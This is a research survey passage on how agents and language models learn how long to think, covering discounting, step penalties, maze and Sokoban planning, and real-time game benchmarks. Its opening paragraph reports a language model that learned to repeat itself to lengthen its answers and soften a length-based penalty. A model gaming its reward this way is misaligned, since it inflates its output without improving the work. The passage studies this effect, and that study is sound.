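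Language models can learn to stall in a similar way. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a reward that penalised short wrong answers more than long ones, to encourage a model to keep working when it was unlikely to be right. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its working on hard questions by repeating itself. Fatemi and colleagues found a related effect without any discount. They trained a model on four problems that it never solved, so every answer received a reward of −0.5. The learning algorithm, PPO, averages its loss over the tokens in an answer, so a longer answer spreads the same penalty over more tokens, and the answers grew longer.

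A thought may also take much less time than an action. If it takes 1/m as long, Hanna and Corrado suggest discounting it by γ^(1/m). In Jensen and colleagues' maze, a simulated path takes 30% as long as a real step, so a discount of 0.9 per real step would correspond to about 0.97 per simulation. In the example where thinking raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, up to 14 simulations would then be worthwhile, compared with 4 if each counted as a full step. A designer who applied the same γ to thoughts and actions would train the agent to think too little.

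Without a discount (γ = 1), an agent loses nothing by thinking longer unless something else limits it. Any improvement, however small, then justifies any amount of thought. The proof that an optimal policy never thinks also fails, because an agent gains nothing by collecting the same reward sooner. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training of language models uses this setting. This causes no mathematical trouble because every answer eventually ends, but it leaves the maximum length as the main limit on thinking.

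In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, two models that received a reward of 1 for each correct answer wrote longer and longer reasoning until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Their accuracy in training then declined because many answers ran past the limit.

### Discounting the reasoning of language models

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They didn't count the final answer's tokens in K or discount a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy fell slightly because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

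For γ close to 1, the expected reward is approximately

$$p\,\bigl[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr]$$

where p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones. Because 1 − γ is tiny, accuracy matters most, and length mainly decides between strategies that are equally accurate. With a smaller γ, brevity can win outright, as in this invented example.

| Strategy | Discounted reward, γ = 0.9999 | Discounted reward, γ = 0.999 |
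|---|---|---|
| 90% correct, 400 tokens | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| 90% correct, 300 tokens | 0.873 | 0.667 |
| 85% correct, 100 tokens | 0.842 | 0.769 |

Ayoub and colleagues prove that if a model has a finite number of strategies, there is always some γ below 1 that puts accuracy first. Their formula for how close γ must be to 1 is of little practical use, because the required gap shrinks extremely fast as the number of possible states grows, and a language model has an enormous number of them. So they tried several values and, among those that matched the accuracy of undiscounted training, kept the one that produced the shortest answers.

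They then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on harder competition problems.

| Model and test | Tokens without and with a discount | Accuracy without and with a discount |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 218 and 170 | 91.1% and 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 125 and 109 | 80.9% and 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 491 and 385 | 64.8% and 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 328 and 258 | 24.5% and 24.8% |
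| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 1,060 and 708 | 36.9% and 35.7% |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 1,134 and 716 | 51.0% and 61.0% |

Answers became 13 to 37% shorter in these tests, with little or no loss of accuracy. The large accuracy gain on AMC 2023 is weak evidence that brevity improves reasoning, since that test has only 40 problems. The researchers also chose each γ because it preserved accuracy in training, so the results show only that a suitable discount exists. When they varied γ for another model, smaller values reliably shortened its answers but could make them less accurate.

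How the discount is applied also matters. Ayoub and colleagues reduced the reward for the answer as a whole. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* instead applied the discount token by token, so text far from the end received less credit for a correct answer. With γ at 0.999, a useful idea 2,000 tokens before the end would receive only about 14% of the credit. With a lower γ for the correctness reward, the model switched approaches more often, quickly gave up on ones that didn't lead straight to an answer, and performed worse.

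Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, identify a further problem with GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group consists of two correct answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, and γ is 0.99999, their rewards differ by only 0.001. After the division they become +1 and −1, as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. A discount the designer meant to be negligible then has as much influence as correctness. Kassenaar and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the division.

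They also object that a single discount puts the same pressure on easy and hard questions, which is only partly right. Each extra token reduces the reward by the same proportion, but the number of tokens worth using depends on how much they improve the chance of success. With γ at 0.9999, a model should use at most 540 tokens to raise that chance from 0.9 to 0.95, but up to 17,900 to raise it from 0.1 to 0.6. The model still has to learn which questions benefit enough from more thinking to justify it.

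Kassenaar and colleagues had a small model begin each response by choosing one of three modes. The reward for a correct answer in the quickest mode started at 1.3 and shrank by about 0.016% per token. In the middle mode it started at 1.2 and shrank more slowly, and in the longest mode it stayed at 1 regardless of length. The quickest mode therefore gave the highest reward for correct answers up to about 800 tokens, the middle mode from there to about 3,000, and the longest mode beyond that.

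On 500 competition problems, the average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The reduction in tokens was larger on GSM8K (76%) and smaller on AIME (12%), where most problems need long working. These results can't be credited to the discounts alone, because the two shorter modes also had hard token limits during training, and another training term kept the model from settling on one mode. The researchers also removed the discounts for the last third of training.

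A model could also learn to work under several discount rates. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes pairing each rate with a different instruction during training, from "Work as quickly as possible" for a steep discount to "Take as much time as needed" for a mild one. A user could then change how long the model thinks by changing the instruction, without retraining it.

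## Learned pauses in worlds that wait

We can calculate how long an agent should be willing to think from a discount factor or a step penalty, but we need experiments to find out whether agents actually learn to think that long. The simplest experiments use worlds that stay still while the agent thinks, such as a maze or a Sokoban level. Thinking still uses up time or reward, but the agent's situation is the same when it finishes.

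### Planning routes in a 20-second maze

Jensen and colleagues used a maze of sixteen squares with edges that wrap around, so an agent that walks off the left side reappears on the right. The agent can see the walls but has to find the goal by exploring. Each time it reaches the goal, it earns a reward and starts again from a random square. The walls and the goal stay the same for the whole 20-second episode, so the agent spends most of it returning to a goal it has already found.

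To simulate a path, the agent's network picks an imaginary move with the same policy it uses for real ones and predicts where that move would lead. It repeats this up to eight times, stopping early if the path reaches the square where it predicts the goal is. The network's next input includes the imagined moves and whether they reached the goal. A simulation gives the network another chance to use the facts it already has about the maze, without adding new ones.

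The training objective adds up the rewards in an episode without a discount, so a simulation uses up only time. A simulation takes 120 milliseconds and a real move takes 400, so simulating is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 of a move on average. A wrong turn usually wastes two moves, one out and one back, so a simulation is worthwhile if it makes a wrong turn more than 15 percentage points less likely. The agent's inputs also include the elapsed time.

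After training, about 30% of the agent's choices were simulations and the rest were moves. Simulations took only about 11% of its time because they are quicker than moves. Seven moves and three simulations take 3.16 seconds, of which the simulations take 0.36. Over a whole episode, the agent ran roughly 19 simulations and made 44 moves, compared with the 50 moves it could have made without thinking.

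The agent simulated most at the start of a trip and when it was far from the goal, sometimes several times in a row. Close to the goal it usually just moved.

### Forcing, forbidding and shuffling thought

An agent might simulate often without benefiting from it, so the researchers controlled the number of simulations. In one test, after the agent had found the goal and started its second trip, they made it run a set number of simulations, then blocked any more until it got back to the goal. The more simulations it ran, the fewer moves it needed, up to at least 15 simulations.

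Most of the benefit came from the content of the simulated paths rather than from the extra processing alone. When the researchers repeated the test but blanked out the results of each simulation, the improvement was much weaker.

They also looked at how a single simulation changes the agent's next move. From the same position in the same maze, with the network in the same internal state, they sampled one simulated path that reached the goal and one that didn't. The agent became more likely to take a simulated path's first move if that path reached the goal, and less likely if it didn't.

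Fifteen simulations take as long as four and a half moves (1.8 seconds), which is a lot to save by finding a shorter route in a maze of sixteen squares. The agent normally stops well before fifteen, even though more thinking would still shorten its route. It should stop early, because it could spend the same time walking.

The agent collected fewer rewards per episode when it could not simulate, and also when it ran its usual number of simulations at random moments. It had therefore learned when to think as well as how to use the results.

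These tests show that the simulations improve performance, but they don't show that 30% is the best share. That would require comparing it with, say, 15% and 60% across whole episodes. The test without simulations may also exaggerate their value, because the network had learned to rely on them. An agent that never had the option might have learned to act better without them.

Practice made the agents more reflexive. Networks with 60, 80 and 100 units all simulated more early in training than later. The smaller networks often simulated more than larger ones that earned the same reward. This fits Hanna and Corrado's argument that thinking makes up for a policy that isn't yet good enough. But the agents still thought regularly after eight million episodes. By then, an agent had seen only about 3% of the roughly 270 million possible combinations of walls and goal, so it could hardly have memorised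 the right move for each.

Jensen and colleagues report results only for 20-second episodes, so we can't tell whether an agent trained with ten or sixty seconds would spend more or less time thinking. The difference might be small. A simulation mostly helps with the current trip, and each second of it takes the time of two and a half moves, however long the episode is. The value of a second changes only near the end, when the agent may not have time for another trip.

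In an alternative version, each imagined move took 24 milliseconds, so a path of two moves took 48 milliseconds and a path of eight took 192. Compared with the flat 120 milliseconds, planning takes less time near the goal and more time far from it. This doesn't test what happens when all thinking becomes faster or slower.

### People and rats in similar mazes

The researchers also had 94 people navigate the same kind of maze online, in forty 20-second episodes, for a bonus of a fifth of a cent per trip. They estimated how long each person thought before each move as the response time minus the time that person needed to see the maze and press a key. They measured that delay in separate episodes where the screen showed the best route.

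Like the agent, people thought longest before the first move of a trip and when they were far from the goal. The researchers also moved the agent along each person's route and recorded how likely it was to start a simulation at every point. The correlation between this probability and the person's thinking time averaged 0.186, which is well above chance but accounts for only about 3% of the variation in thinking time.

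Distance to the goal alone predicted people's thinking times better than the agent did, with a correlation of 0.272. Accounting for distance reduced the agent's correlation to 0.070. Most of the resemblance therefore comes from both people and the agent thinking longer about longer routes, as almost any planner would. The small remaining correlation suggests that the agent also captures something else about when people think, but it is weak evidence that people plan by the same method.

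Jensen and colleagues then reanalysed brain recordings from three rats in a similar maze. When a rat pauses, cells in its hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, sometimes fire in an order that traces a path through the maze. The rats were more likely to take the first step of such a path if it led to the goal. The researchers could show that successful paths cause this effect in the agent, but they could not show causation in the rats, because a rat that already intended to take a good route might also be more likely to replay it.

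Unlike the people, the rats didn't stay longer at the last reward when the next goal was further away. The timing of the rewards may explain this difference. The rats had to finish drinking, and then 5 to 15 seconds had to pass before the next reward became available. The researchers suggest that the rats could plan during this time without losing much, whereas people in the online maze lost walking time whenever they stopped to think.

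### Walking in circles before a push

The Sokoban network can gain time to think only by walking in circles. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced this type of network, which carries an internal memory from one move to the next. This lets it begin a plan on one move and improve it on later ones. A network without this memory starts over with each new picture of the level, so it gains nothing by pausing.

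Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five moves. The circling could have been aimless, so the researchers looked for signs that the network was using the time to plan.

A simple model, called a probe, was trained to predict from the network's internal activity which way it would later push each box. The probe's predictions were scored from 0 to 100%, counting both missed and false ones. On hard levels, the score was 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at comparable moments when the network wasn't circling. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. The network therefore tends to circle when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it does. This is only a correlation, and the faster improvement may be partly because a poor plan has more room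 to improve.

Two interventions give stronger evidence. When the researchers held the network still for six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. In another test, they waited until the network was about to walk a circle, then held it still for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, its next moves matched those it would have made after the circle for at least 30 moves. Most circles therefore mattered because they gave the network time, though some of the others may have been accidental.

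Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could wait in place. A move still carried a penalty of 0.1, while waiting carried a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the networks waited and the less they circled. The total number of steps spent waiting and circling stayed about the same or fell slightly. The researchers did not count circles after the last box placement of a level, because a network that gets stuck tends to circle until time runs out. Those circles don't affect the score, since every move carries the same penalty and none can solve the level.

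This experiment shows that reducing the penalty for waiting can change how a network pauses. But the networks didn't pause more overall, which is puzzling because the penalty had fallen by up to half. The training discount may explain this, as the calculation below shows.

The researchers found little sign that the network keeps track of its own circling. A probe trained to detect whether the network was in a circle scored 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The habit may come from a policy that avoids pushing boxes until a plan has formed, without any separate decision to stop and think.

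### Plans that steer the agent

The argument that pauses improve plans depends on the network using the information that the probes read. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by editing the internal activity of a similar network. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the activity so that the network represented the short route as one it would not use.

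With edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long way round in 98.8% of cases. In levels where it had to choose a route for a box, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar strength succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. The plans therefore help cause the agent's behaviour, at least in levels built to offer a clear choice. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on standard levels and changed the direction of a push as intended about half the time. Many failures came when the new direction would have trapped a box.

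Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, and its plans became steadily more accurate during the wait. They also saved a copy of the network after every million moves of early training, and copies with clearer plans benefited more from the five extra steps. That is a correlation, and general improvement during training could explain both the clearer plans and the larger benefit.

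The two groups disagree about how the network makes its plans. Bush and colleagues describe a kind of search that extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaces routes that turn out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network generates several plans and picks the one with the highest value, though they have low confidence in this conclusion. A pause could help either way, since both groups found that plans improve with more steps.

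### More time than the network takes for itself

Guez and colleagues found that extra time helps even networks that have already learned to pause. When they forced trained networks to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level, the networks solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simpler network with a memory, but without the grid-like structure of the main one, didn't improve, so extra steps are useful only if a network has learned to use them.

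In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On many of the levels that the network solved only with extra steps, it failed without them because it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early and blocked the way for the others.

The effect of thinking first varied considerably between levels, which the averages don't show. It let the network avoid detours in one level but led to a slower solution in another. Some of the most extreme cases came from larger puzzles, which the network could attempt after the researchers replaced its final layers. It solved one of these with up to 16 extra thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, and it solved another only with 128. For most collections of these larger puzzles, two to four extra steps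 helped a little and further steps did not.

The network gained most of its ability to benefit from extra time within the first 70 million of about two billion training steps. After 200 million steps, the benefit levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network was getting better at deciding when to think, which would make the forced steps less useful.

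### What a pause is worth in Sokoban

The network doesn't take the six extra steps on its own, even though they help. Whether it should take them depends on how one scores the result.

Suppose the boxes in the earlier example, a level with a 30-move solution, reach their targets at moves 12, 18, 24 and 30. Without a discount, the network earns 11 if it solves the level and −9 if it traps the last box. The difference is 20, of which 9 comes from the extra penalties in an unsolved level. A pause lowers the total reward by only 0.1, or by nothing if the network fails anyway, because the episode then lasts 120 steps with or without the pause.

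The network solved about 77% of medium levels. At that rate, a pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least 0.4 percentage points, and six pauses are worthwhile if they raise it by at least 2.4. The measured gain of 4.7% is more than that, whether it is in percentage points or relative.

But the network didn't train on this score. In training, Taufeeque and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 and a time limit that varied at random between 91 and 120 steps. The change in the limit hardly matters. With the average training limit and no discount, six pauses would need to add 2.6 points instead of 2.4. The discount matters much more, because it shrinks the reward for finishing at move 30 to about 41% of its full size. Solving the level is then worth about 4.36 at the start. A pause costs the step penalty plus 3% of that value:

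$$0.1 + 0.03\times 4.36 \approx 0.23$$

| | No discount, limit of 120 steps | Discount of 0.97, limit of 91 to 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Return if the network solves the level | 11 | 4.4 |
| Return if it traps the last box | −9 | −1.4 |
| Gain in success that justifies one pause | 0.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Gain in success that justifies six pauses | 2.4 points | 22 points |

Under the discount, taking six extra pauses on every medium level would lower the return, even though it would solve more levels. The comparison slightly overstates the loss from pausing, because some of the six forced steps replace circles that the network would have walked anyway, and a better plan can also shorten the solution. A pause that saves one later move roughly offsets its own delay. Still, the gap between 4.7 and 22 is large. The network may well be thinking too little to solve as many levels as it can,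 but about enough to maximise the return it trained on.

The network also learned its habits on easier levels. By the end of training, it solved more than 99% of new levels of that kind, so pausing could raise its average success rate by less than one percentage point. Pausing was useful only on the few levels where the first pushes were risky or where a pause would save moves later.

The same calculation may explain why a smaller penalty for waiting didn't lead to more pausing overall. Lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the total reward lost per wait in this example only from 0.23 to 0.18, because more than half of the original loss comes from the discount. Researchers could test this by retraining the network with a discount factor closer to 1 and checking whether it pauses for longer.

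Guez and colleagues used a much smaller step penalty of 0.01. Without a discount, six pauses would have to raise success by only about 0.4 points to be worthwhile. But with a discount of 0.97, a single pause would still lower the return by about 0.19, almost entirely because of the discount. A designer who looked only at the step penalty would think that training barely discouraged pauses.

### Thoughts with an explicit price

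Chen and colleagues penalized thinking more directly, by subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each thought. In their planning task, an agent starts at the top of a branching tree of eleven states and moves down it, collecting a positive or negative reward at each state. Before it moves, it can look up states one at a time. Each look reveals the state's reward and where the agent can go from there, and subtracts 0.24 from the agent's reward. The agent decides when to stop looking and start moving.

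The agent's input includes the elapsed time, and an episode ends after 100 steps, but this limit should rarely matter because the penalty for each look gives the agent a reason to stop much sooner. A hundred looks would bring a total penalty of 24, three times the largest single reward in the tree.

How much the agent should look depends on what it has already found. Suppose it is planning for a final choice between two states, each with a reward that is equally likely to be −8, −4, −2, −1, 1, 2, 4 or 8, the values Chen and colleagues used. If the agent picks without looking, it earns 0 on average. If it looks up one state, it can take that reward if it is positive and try the other state if it isn't. This earns 1.875 on average, so the first look is easily worth a penalty of 0.24. The value of a second look depends on what the first one found.

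| Reward found by the first look | Average gain from a second look | Best choice at a price of 0.24 | Best choice at a price of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or −8 | 0 | Stop | Stop |
| 4 or −4 | 0.5 | Look | Stop |
| 2 or −2 | 1.0 | Look | Look |
| 1 or −1 | 1.375 | Look | Look |

After finding an 8, the agent should choose that state, and after finding a −8, it should choose the other one, because these are the highest and lowest possible values. A second look wouldn't change either choice. As the penalty for looking grows, the agent should first give up the looks that are least likely to change its choice.

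The trained agents behaved in a broadly similar way. They preferred to look further along paths that had produced high rewards so far, and this preference grew stronger when the researchers raised the penalty for each look. Because the researchers set the penalty themselves, this is causal evidence that it affects what an agent thinks about. These agents could also choose which part of the tree to examine. Jensen and colleagues' agent could learn only when and how often to simulate, because its simulations always followed its current policy.

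People who did the same task showed a similar preference for promising paths, and both they and the agents looked most at states near the start. But people had 15 seconds for each tree and no penalty for looking, whereas the agents were penalized for each look and had more steps than they needed. Because the same pattern appeared under both constraints, we can't tell from it whether people were responding to the deadline or limiting their mental effort. Unlike the agents, people also went back to earlier states more often than chance.

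The pattern of thinking in these models is more informative than the amount, because the researchers chose the penalties for thinking in each task. In a model of people choosing between snacks, the penalty was 0.005 for continuing to consider the same snack and 0.12 for switching to another. In a model of monkeys choosing between pictures, the researchers set these penalties to 0.07 and 0.1, partly to reflect the monkeys' faster responses. If an agent thinks for about as long as an animal, that is therefore weak evidence that the animal faces the same penalty. Like people choosing among three snacks, the snack-choosing agent soon stopped paying attention to the worst one. This similarity is more informative because the penalties don't obviously determine it.

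An agent may fail to discover useful thoughts even when the penalty for thinking is small. In another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to accept or reject an offer whose value depended on a sequence of objects arranged in a loop. To work out that value, it had to simulate the objects in order, with a penalty of 0.02 for each. Early in training, the agent couldn't know which objects were relevant, so it was hard to learn which simulations had contributed to a good decision. The researchers therefore added an extra penalty for simulating irrelevant objects, which started at 0.1 and fell to zero over the first quarter of training. The trained agent simulated the next object in the sequence 97% of the time.

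## Choosing how long to plan while the world moves

Unlike a maze or a Sokoban level, a video game or a road can change while an agent is thinking. Other things keep moving, so a plan may be out of date by the time it is ready.

In a Markov decision process, the world changes only when the agent acts, however long it thinks first. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers who apply the model to real-time problems rely on tricks, such as pausing the simulator while the agent chooses or making the agent choose so fast that the delay hardly matters.

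### A fixed delay of one step

Ramstedt and Pal instead give the agent exactly one time step to choose each action. During that step, the world moves on under the action that the agent chose before. A driving agent that sees a pedestrian at step 10 therefore can't turn the wheel until step 11. What happens next depends on the state and on the action already under way, so the agent needs both as input. The chance of moving from one such pair to the next is

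$$P(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

where p describes how the world moves under the old action and π describes how the agent chooses the new one at the same time.

This is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process with a constant delay of one step, so existing algorithms still run on it. But Soft Actor-Critic did worse on simulated robots with the delay than without it, apparently because it had to learn from experience that its actions take effect late. An algorithm with the delay built in learned much faster than Soft Actor-Critic when both faced the delay. In four of six tasks, it also beat Soft Actor-Critic running without the delay, though the researchers attribute this to a separate change to the network.

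The one-step delay makes the model more realistic, but it doesn't let the agent choose how long to plan. Every action takes one step to choose, so the agent can't spend four steps on a hard decision and one on an easy one.

### A reflex policy, a planner and a gate

Muppidi and colleagues let the agent choose the delay. They tested this in versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that advance frame by frame whether or not the agent has finished planning. The agent has three parts:

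- The *planner* simulates many lines of play, concentrates on the promising ones and picks the move it has explored most. A neural network guides it by suggesting moves and estimating how good each position is. The planner runs 32 simulations per frame.
- The *reflex policy* plays the move that the planner's network suggests before any search. This takes about two milliseconds.
- The *gate* is a small network that chooses k, the number of frames to plan for, from one to four.

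If the gate chooses four frames, the agent plays reflex moves for the first three while the planner runs 128 simulations, then plays the planner's move on the fourth. The planner starts from the position at the beginning of this period, but its simulations include the three reflex moves, so it looks for a move that suits the position on the fourth frame. This requires a perfect simulator of the game.

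Even if the gate chooses one frame, the shortest option, the planner runs 32 simulations before the agent plays its move on that frame. The agent averages 32 simulations per frame whatever the gate chooses. Over four frames, it can make four moves with 32 simulations each, or three reflex moves followed by one move with 128 simulations.

The value of a state under the gate's policy is

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{k}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})\right]$$

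The sum is the reward the agent receives while the planner works and on the frame when the planner's move takes effect. The last term is the value of the state the agent reaches k frames later, when the gate chooses again. The equation contains no penalty for thinking, so a long plan lowers the return only if the reflex moves made in the meantime do more harm than the better final move does good.

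In Hanna and Corrado's thought MDP, thinking postponed all reward, so discounting alone discouraged it. Here the agent keeps playing and collecting reward while it plans, and the factor γ^k only ensures that training discounts per frame instead of per decision. With γ at 0.99, a reward 40 frames away is worth 67% of its full value. If training discounted once per decision, the reward would still seem to be worth 67% to an agent that made forty single-frame decisions, but 90% to one that got there in ten four-frame plans. Muppidi and colleagues write that this mistake would favour short plans, but when rewards are positive it would favour long ones.

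Choosing k takes very little time. The gate makes one pass through a small network for each plan and reuses features the planner's network has already computed. By comparison, even the shortest search needs 32 simulations, each with its own pass through the planner's network.

The researchers trained the planners first, then froze them and trained the gate. The choice of planner greatly affected scores. In Tetris tests with two-frame plans, a planner trained on single-frame plans scored 85.0, while one trained on two-frame plans scored 11.4. (These tests allowed more search per frame than the main experiments, so the scores are not comparable with those below.) The researchers suggest that a shorter delay gives the network cleaner feedback, and that a better network also produces better reflex moves. They used single-frame planners for Pac-Man and Tetris and a three-frame planner for Snake,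 which did best in that game.

### Results against a fixed amount of planning

The main comparison is with agents that plan for the same amount of time before every move. The table also includes Speed Hex and Speed Go, the two board games with clocks, where a score of 0.5 means the players are evenly matched.

| Game | Best fixed amount | Score with the best fixed amount | Score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
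| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the three moving games, every agent gets the same number of search simulations per frame, so the gate's advantage must come from using them at better moments.

The evidence is strongest for Tetris, where the gate's score is 65% higher. Its leads in Pac-Man and Snake are about 10% and 11%, and may be smaller. In a separate evaluation in an appendix, the gate scored 2,246 in Pac-Man, 44.0 in Tetris and 15.18 in Snake. Against the same fixed amounts, its lead would be less than 5% in Pac-Man, about 2% in Snake and 59% in Tetris.

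The board-game comparison also included two simple rules for using a clock. One always runs the longest search, and the other saves most of its search for the middle of the game. The better of these scored 0.46 in Hex and 0.50 in Go, so the gate doesn't lead only because the other agents ignore the stage of the game.

### When the gate plans for longer

In Pac-Man, the gate mostly chooses to plan for one frame when a ghost is close, two at intermediate distances and four when the nearest ghost is furthest away. A nearby ghost makes the next move more important, but a four-frame plan would leave that move to reflex and produce a better one three frames later, when Pac-Man might already be dead. Muppidi and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the policy plans deeply when the state is dangerous, but in Pac-Man it does the opposite.

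In Tetris, the gate plans for one frame almost only on nearly empty boards, where most placements are fine. It chooses two or four frames when the stack is about 12 rows high and a bad placement could be disastrous. On a 20-row board, that leaves a piece about eight rows to fall at one row per frame, so a four-frame plan uses about half of its fall. The gate evidently learned that a better placement justified the delay.

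The Tetris gate never chooses to plan for three frames, although three is the best fixed planning time. An agent that always plans for the same time has to compromise, whereas the gate can react quickly on some boards and plan longer on others.

The Snake gate mostly plans for one frame on open boards and for three when the snake has few safe moves. Just after the snake eats and grows longer, three-frame plans also rise from 3.2% to 13.5% of the gate's choices.

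These patterns are correlations, so the researchers also blanked out the gate's inputs one at a time. Hiding the elapsed time reduced the Pac-Man score from 2,246 to 1,571, the largest drop in that game. The gate normally plans less toward the end of a Pac-Man episode, which may be why it depends on this input. In Tetris, hiding either the board or the planner's features lowered the score most. In Snake, hiding inputs had little effect and sometimes raised the score by almost a point, so the gate's original lead of 1.6 points there is fairly weak evidence of an advantage.

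### When only a clock runs

In Speed Hex and Speed Go, a plan can't go out of date, but time spent planning leaves the player less time for later moves. In Pac-Man, a slow plan may arrive too late to help, but the agent can't save time for later by planning less now.

The clock gate must therefore spread its search over a whole game. If a player makes 40 moves, a clock of 300 ticks allows an average of 7.5 simulations per move, while 4,100 ticks allow about 102. Reflecting this difference, the Hex gate uses mostly tiny searches on the short clock and a more even mix on the long one. The Go gate shifts in the same way.

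The best fixed amount of search per move depends on how much extra search improves play. Without a clock, a Go player with 64 simulations per move scored 0.71 against one with 32, but a player with 96 scored only 0.60 against one with 64. In Hex, a player with 128 scored 0.69 against one with 32. So the best fixed player used the longest search in Hex but not in Go.

In the main tests, a player who runs out of time can still make reflex moves. When Muppidi and colleagues made a timeout an immediate loss, the Hex gate averaged at least 0.69 against every fixed amount of planning, largely by managing its clock conservatively rather than by playing better Hex.

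The researchers tested both gates with clocks of 300, 1,200, 2,300, 3,500 and 4,100 ticks. According to an appendix, the Go gate trained on twelve lengths from 100 to 5,700 ticks, including all five test lengths. The paper doesn't list the training lengths for Hex. The Go results therefore show that one network can learn different behavior for different clock lengths, but not that it can handle a length it wasn't trained on.

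### Moving the planner to a second processor

In training, the researchers simulated the planning delay by making the agent play the number of reflex moves that would fit into it. To check whether this matched a real delay, they ran the moving games on one graphics processor and the planner on another, without retraining the gate. The games continued with reflex moves while the planner searched, and the planned move took effect when it was ready.

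At nine frames per second, a four-frame plan has 444 milliseconds to finish. On an H100, the fastest of the three processor types, searches took 122 milliseconds on average, and 95% took no more than 205. At this frame rate, scores on all three processor types stayed close to those in simulation. In Tetris, the gate still either reacted or planned deeply.

The arrangement failed when the planner couldn't finish in time. In Tetris on the slowest processor, missed deadlines rose from 0.05% at eight frames per second to 51% at twelve. Pac-Man was more sensitive, with 4 to 30% of deadlines missed at twelve frames per second, depending on the processor. Its scores fell less than one might expect from those figures, probably because the agent falls back on reflex moves when a plan is late, and these are often good enough.

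### Language models in games that keep moving

Most language-model agents are trained in environments that pause while they think, and they do much worse when the environment keeps moving. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small games that can be run live, slowed down or paused. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, passed 75% of them when the game paused for each decision, 57% when the game ran 64 times slower than normal, and 9% at normal speed. The tasks were identical, so most of its failures at normal speed were due to time pressure.

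Longer reasoning helped little. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to very high increased its pass rate from 58% to 66% on versions of the games that didn't require quick action, and from 8% to 9% on the real-time versions.

Slow hardware can also make a model look bad at managing its time, so *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens a model writes. Across 50 games and web tasks, higher reasoning effort helped all six models when the clock was paused. When the clock ran, higher effort lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. Each change amounts to only six or seven tasks, but the results suggest that the right amount of reasoning depends on both how fast the world moves and how much the model gains from reasoning.

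In real-time tests, Tang and colleagues attributed 19% of failures to thinking for too long. In one game of Gomoku, a board game won by getting five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, then rechecked coordinates for 12.5 seconds and ran out of time. The 19% figure is rough because an AI judge assigned the causes of failure.

Speed alone isn't enough either. In a StarCraft test in *Orak* (2025), GPT-4o took about 27 seconds per step and kept its perfect score on an easy level when the game ran in real time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 99 seconds, did not, and neither did GPT-4o mini, which took only 20. Delay may matter less when both players are equally slow. In the competitive games of *OmniGameArena* (2026), counting thinking time reduced each player's actions from about 42 to 18 per game and produced more draws, but mostly left the ranking of the models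 unchanged.

### Dividing time between thought and action

One way to manage the trade-off is to fix the division between planning and acting in advance. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran two models in parallel. One reasoned continuously about a long plan, while the other read whatever the first had written so far and picked a move before each step of the game ended. When the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the score of a planner working alone dropped from 0.92 to 0.05, while the pair's dropped from 0.90 to 0.58. Some of the pair's advantage may come from the extra computation of running two models.

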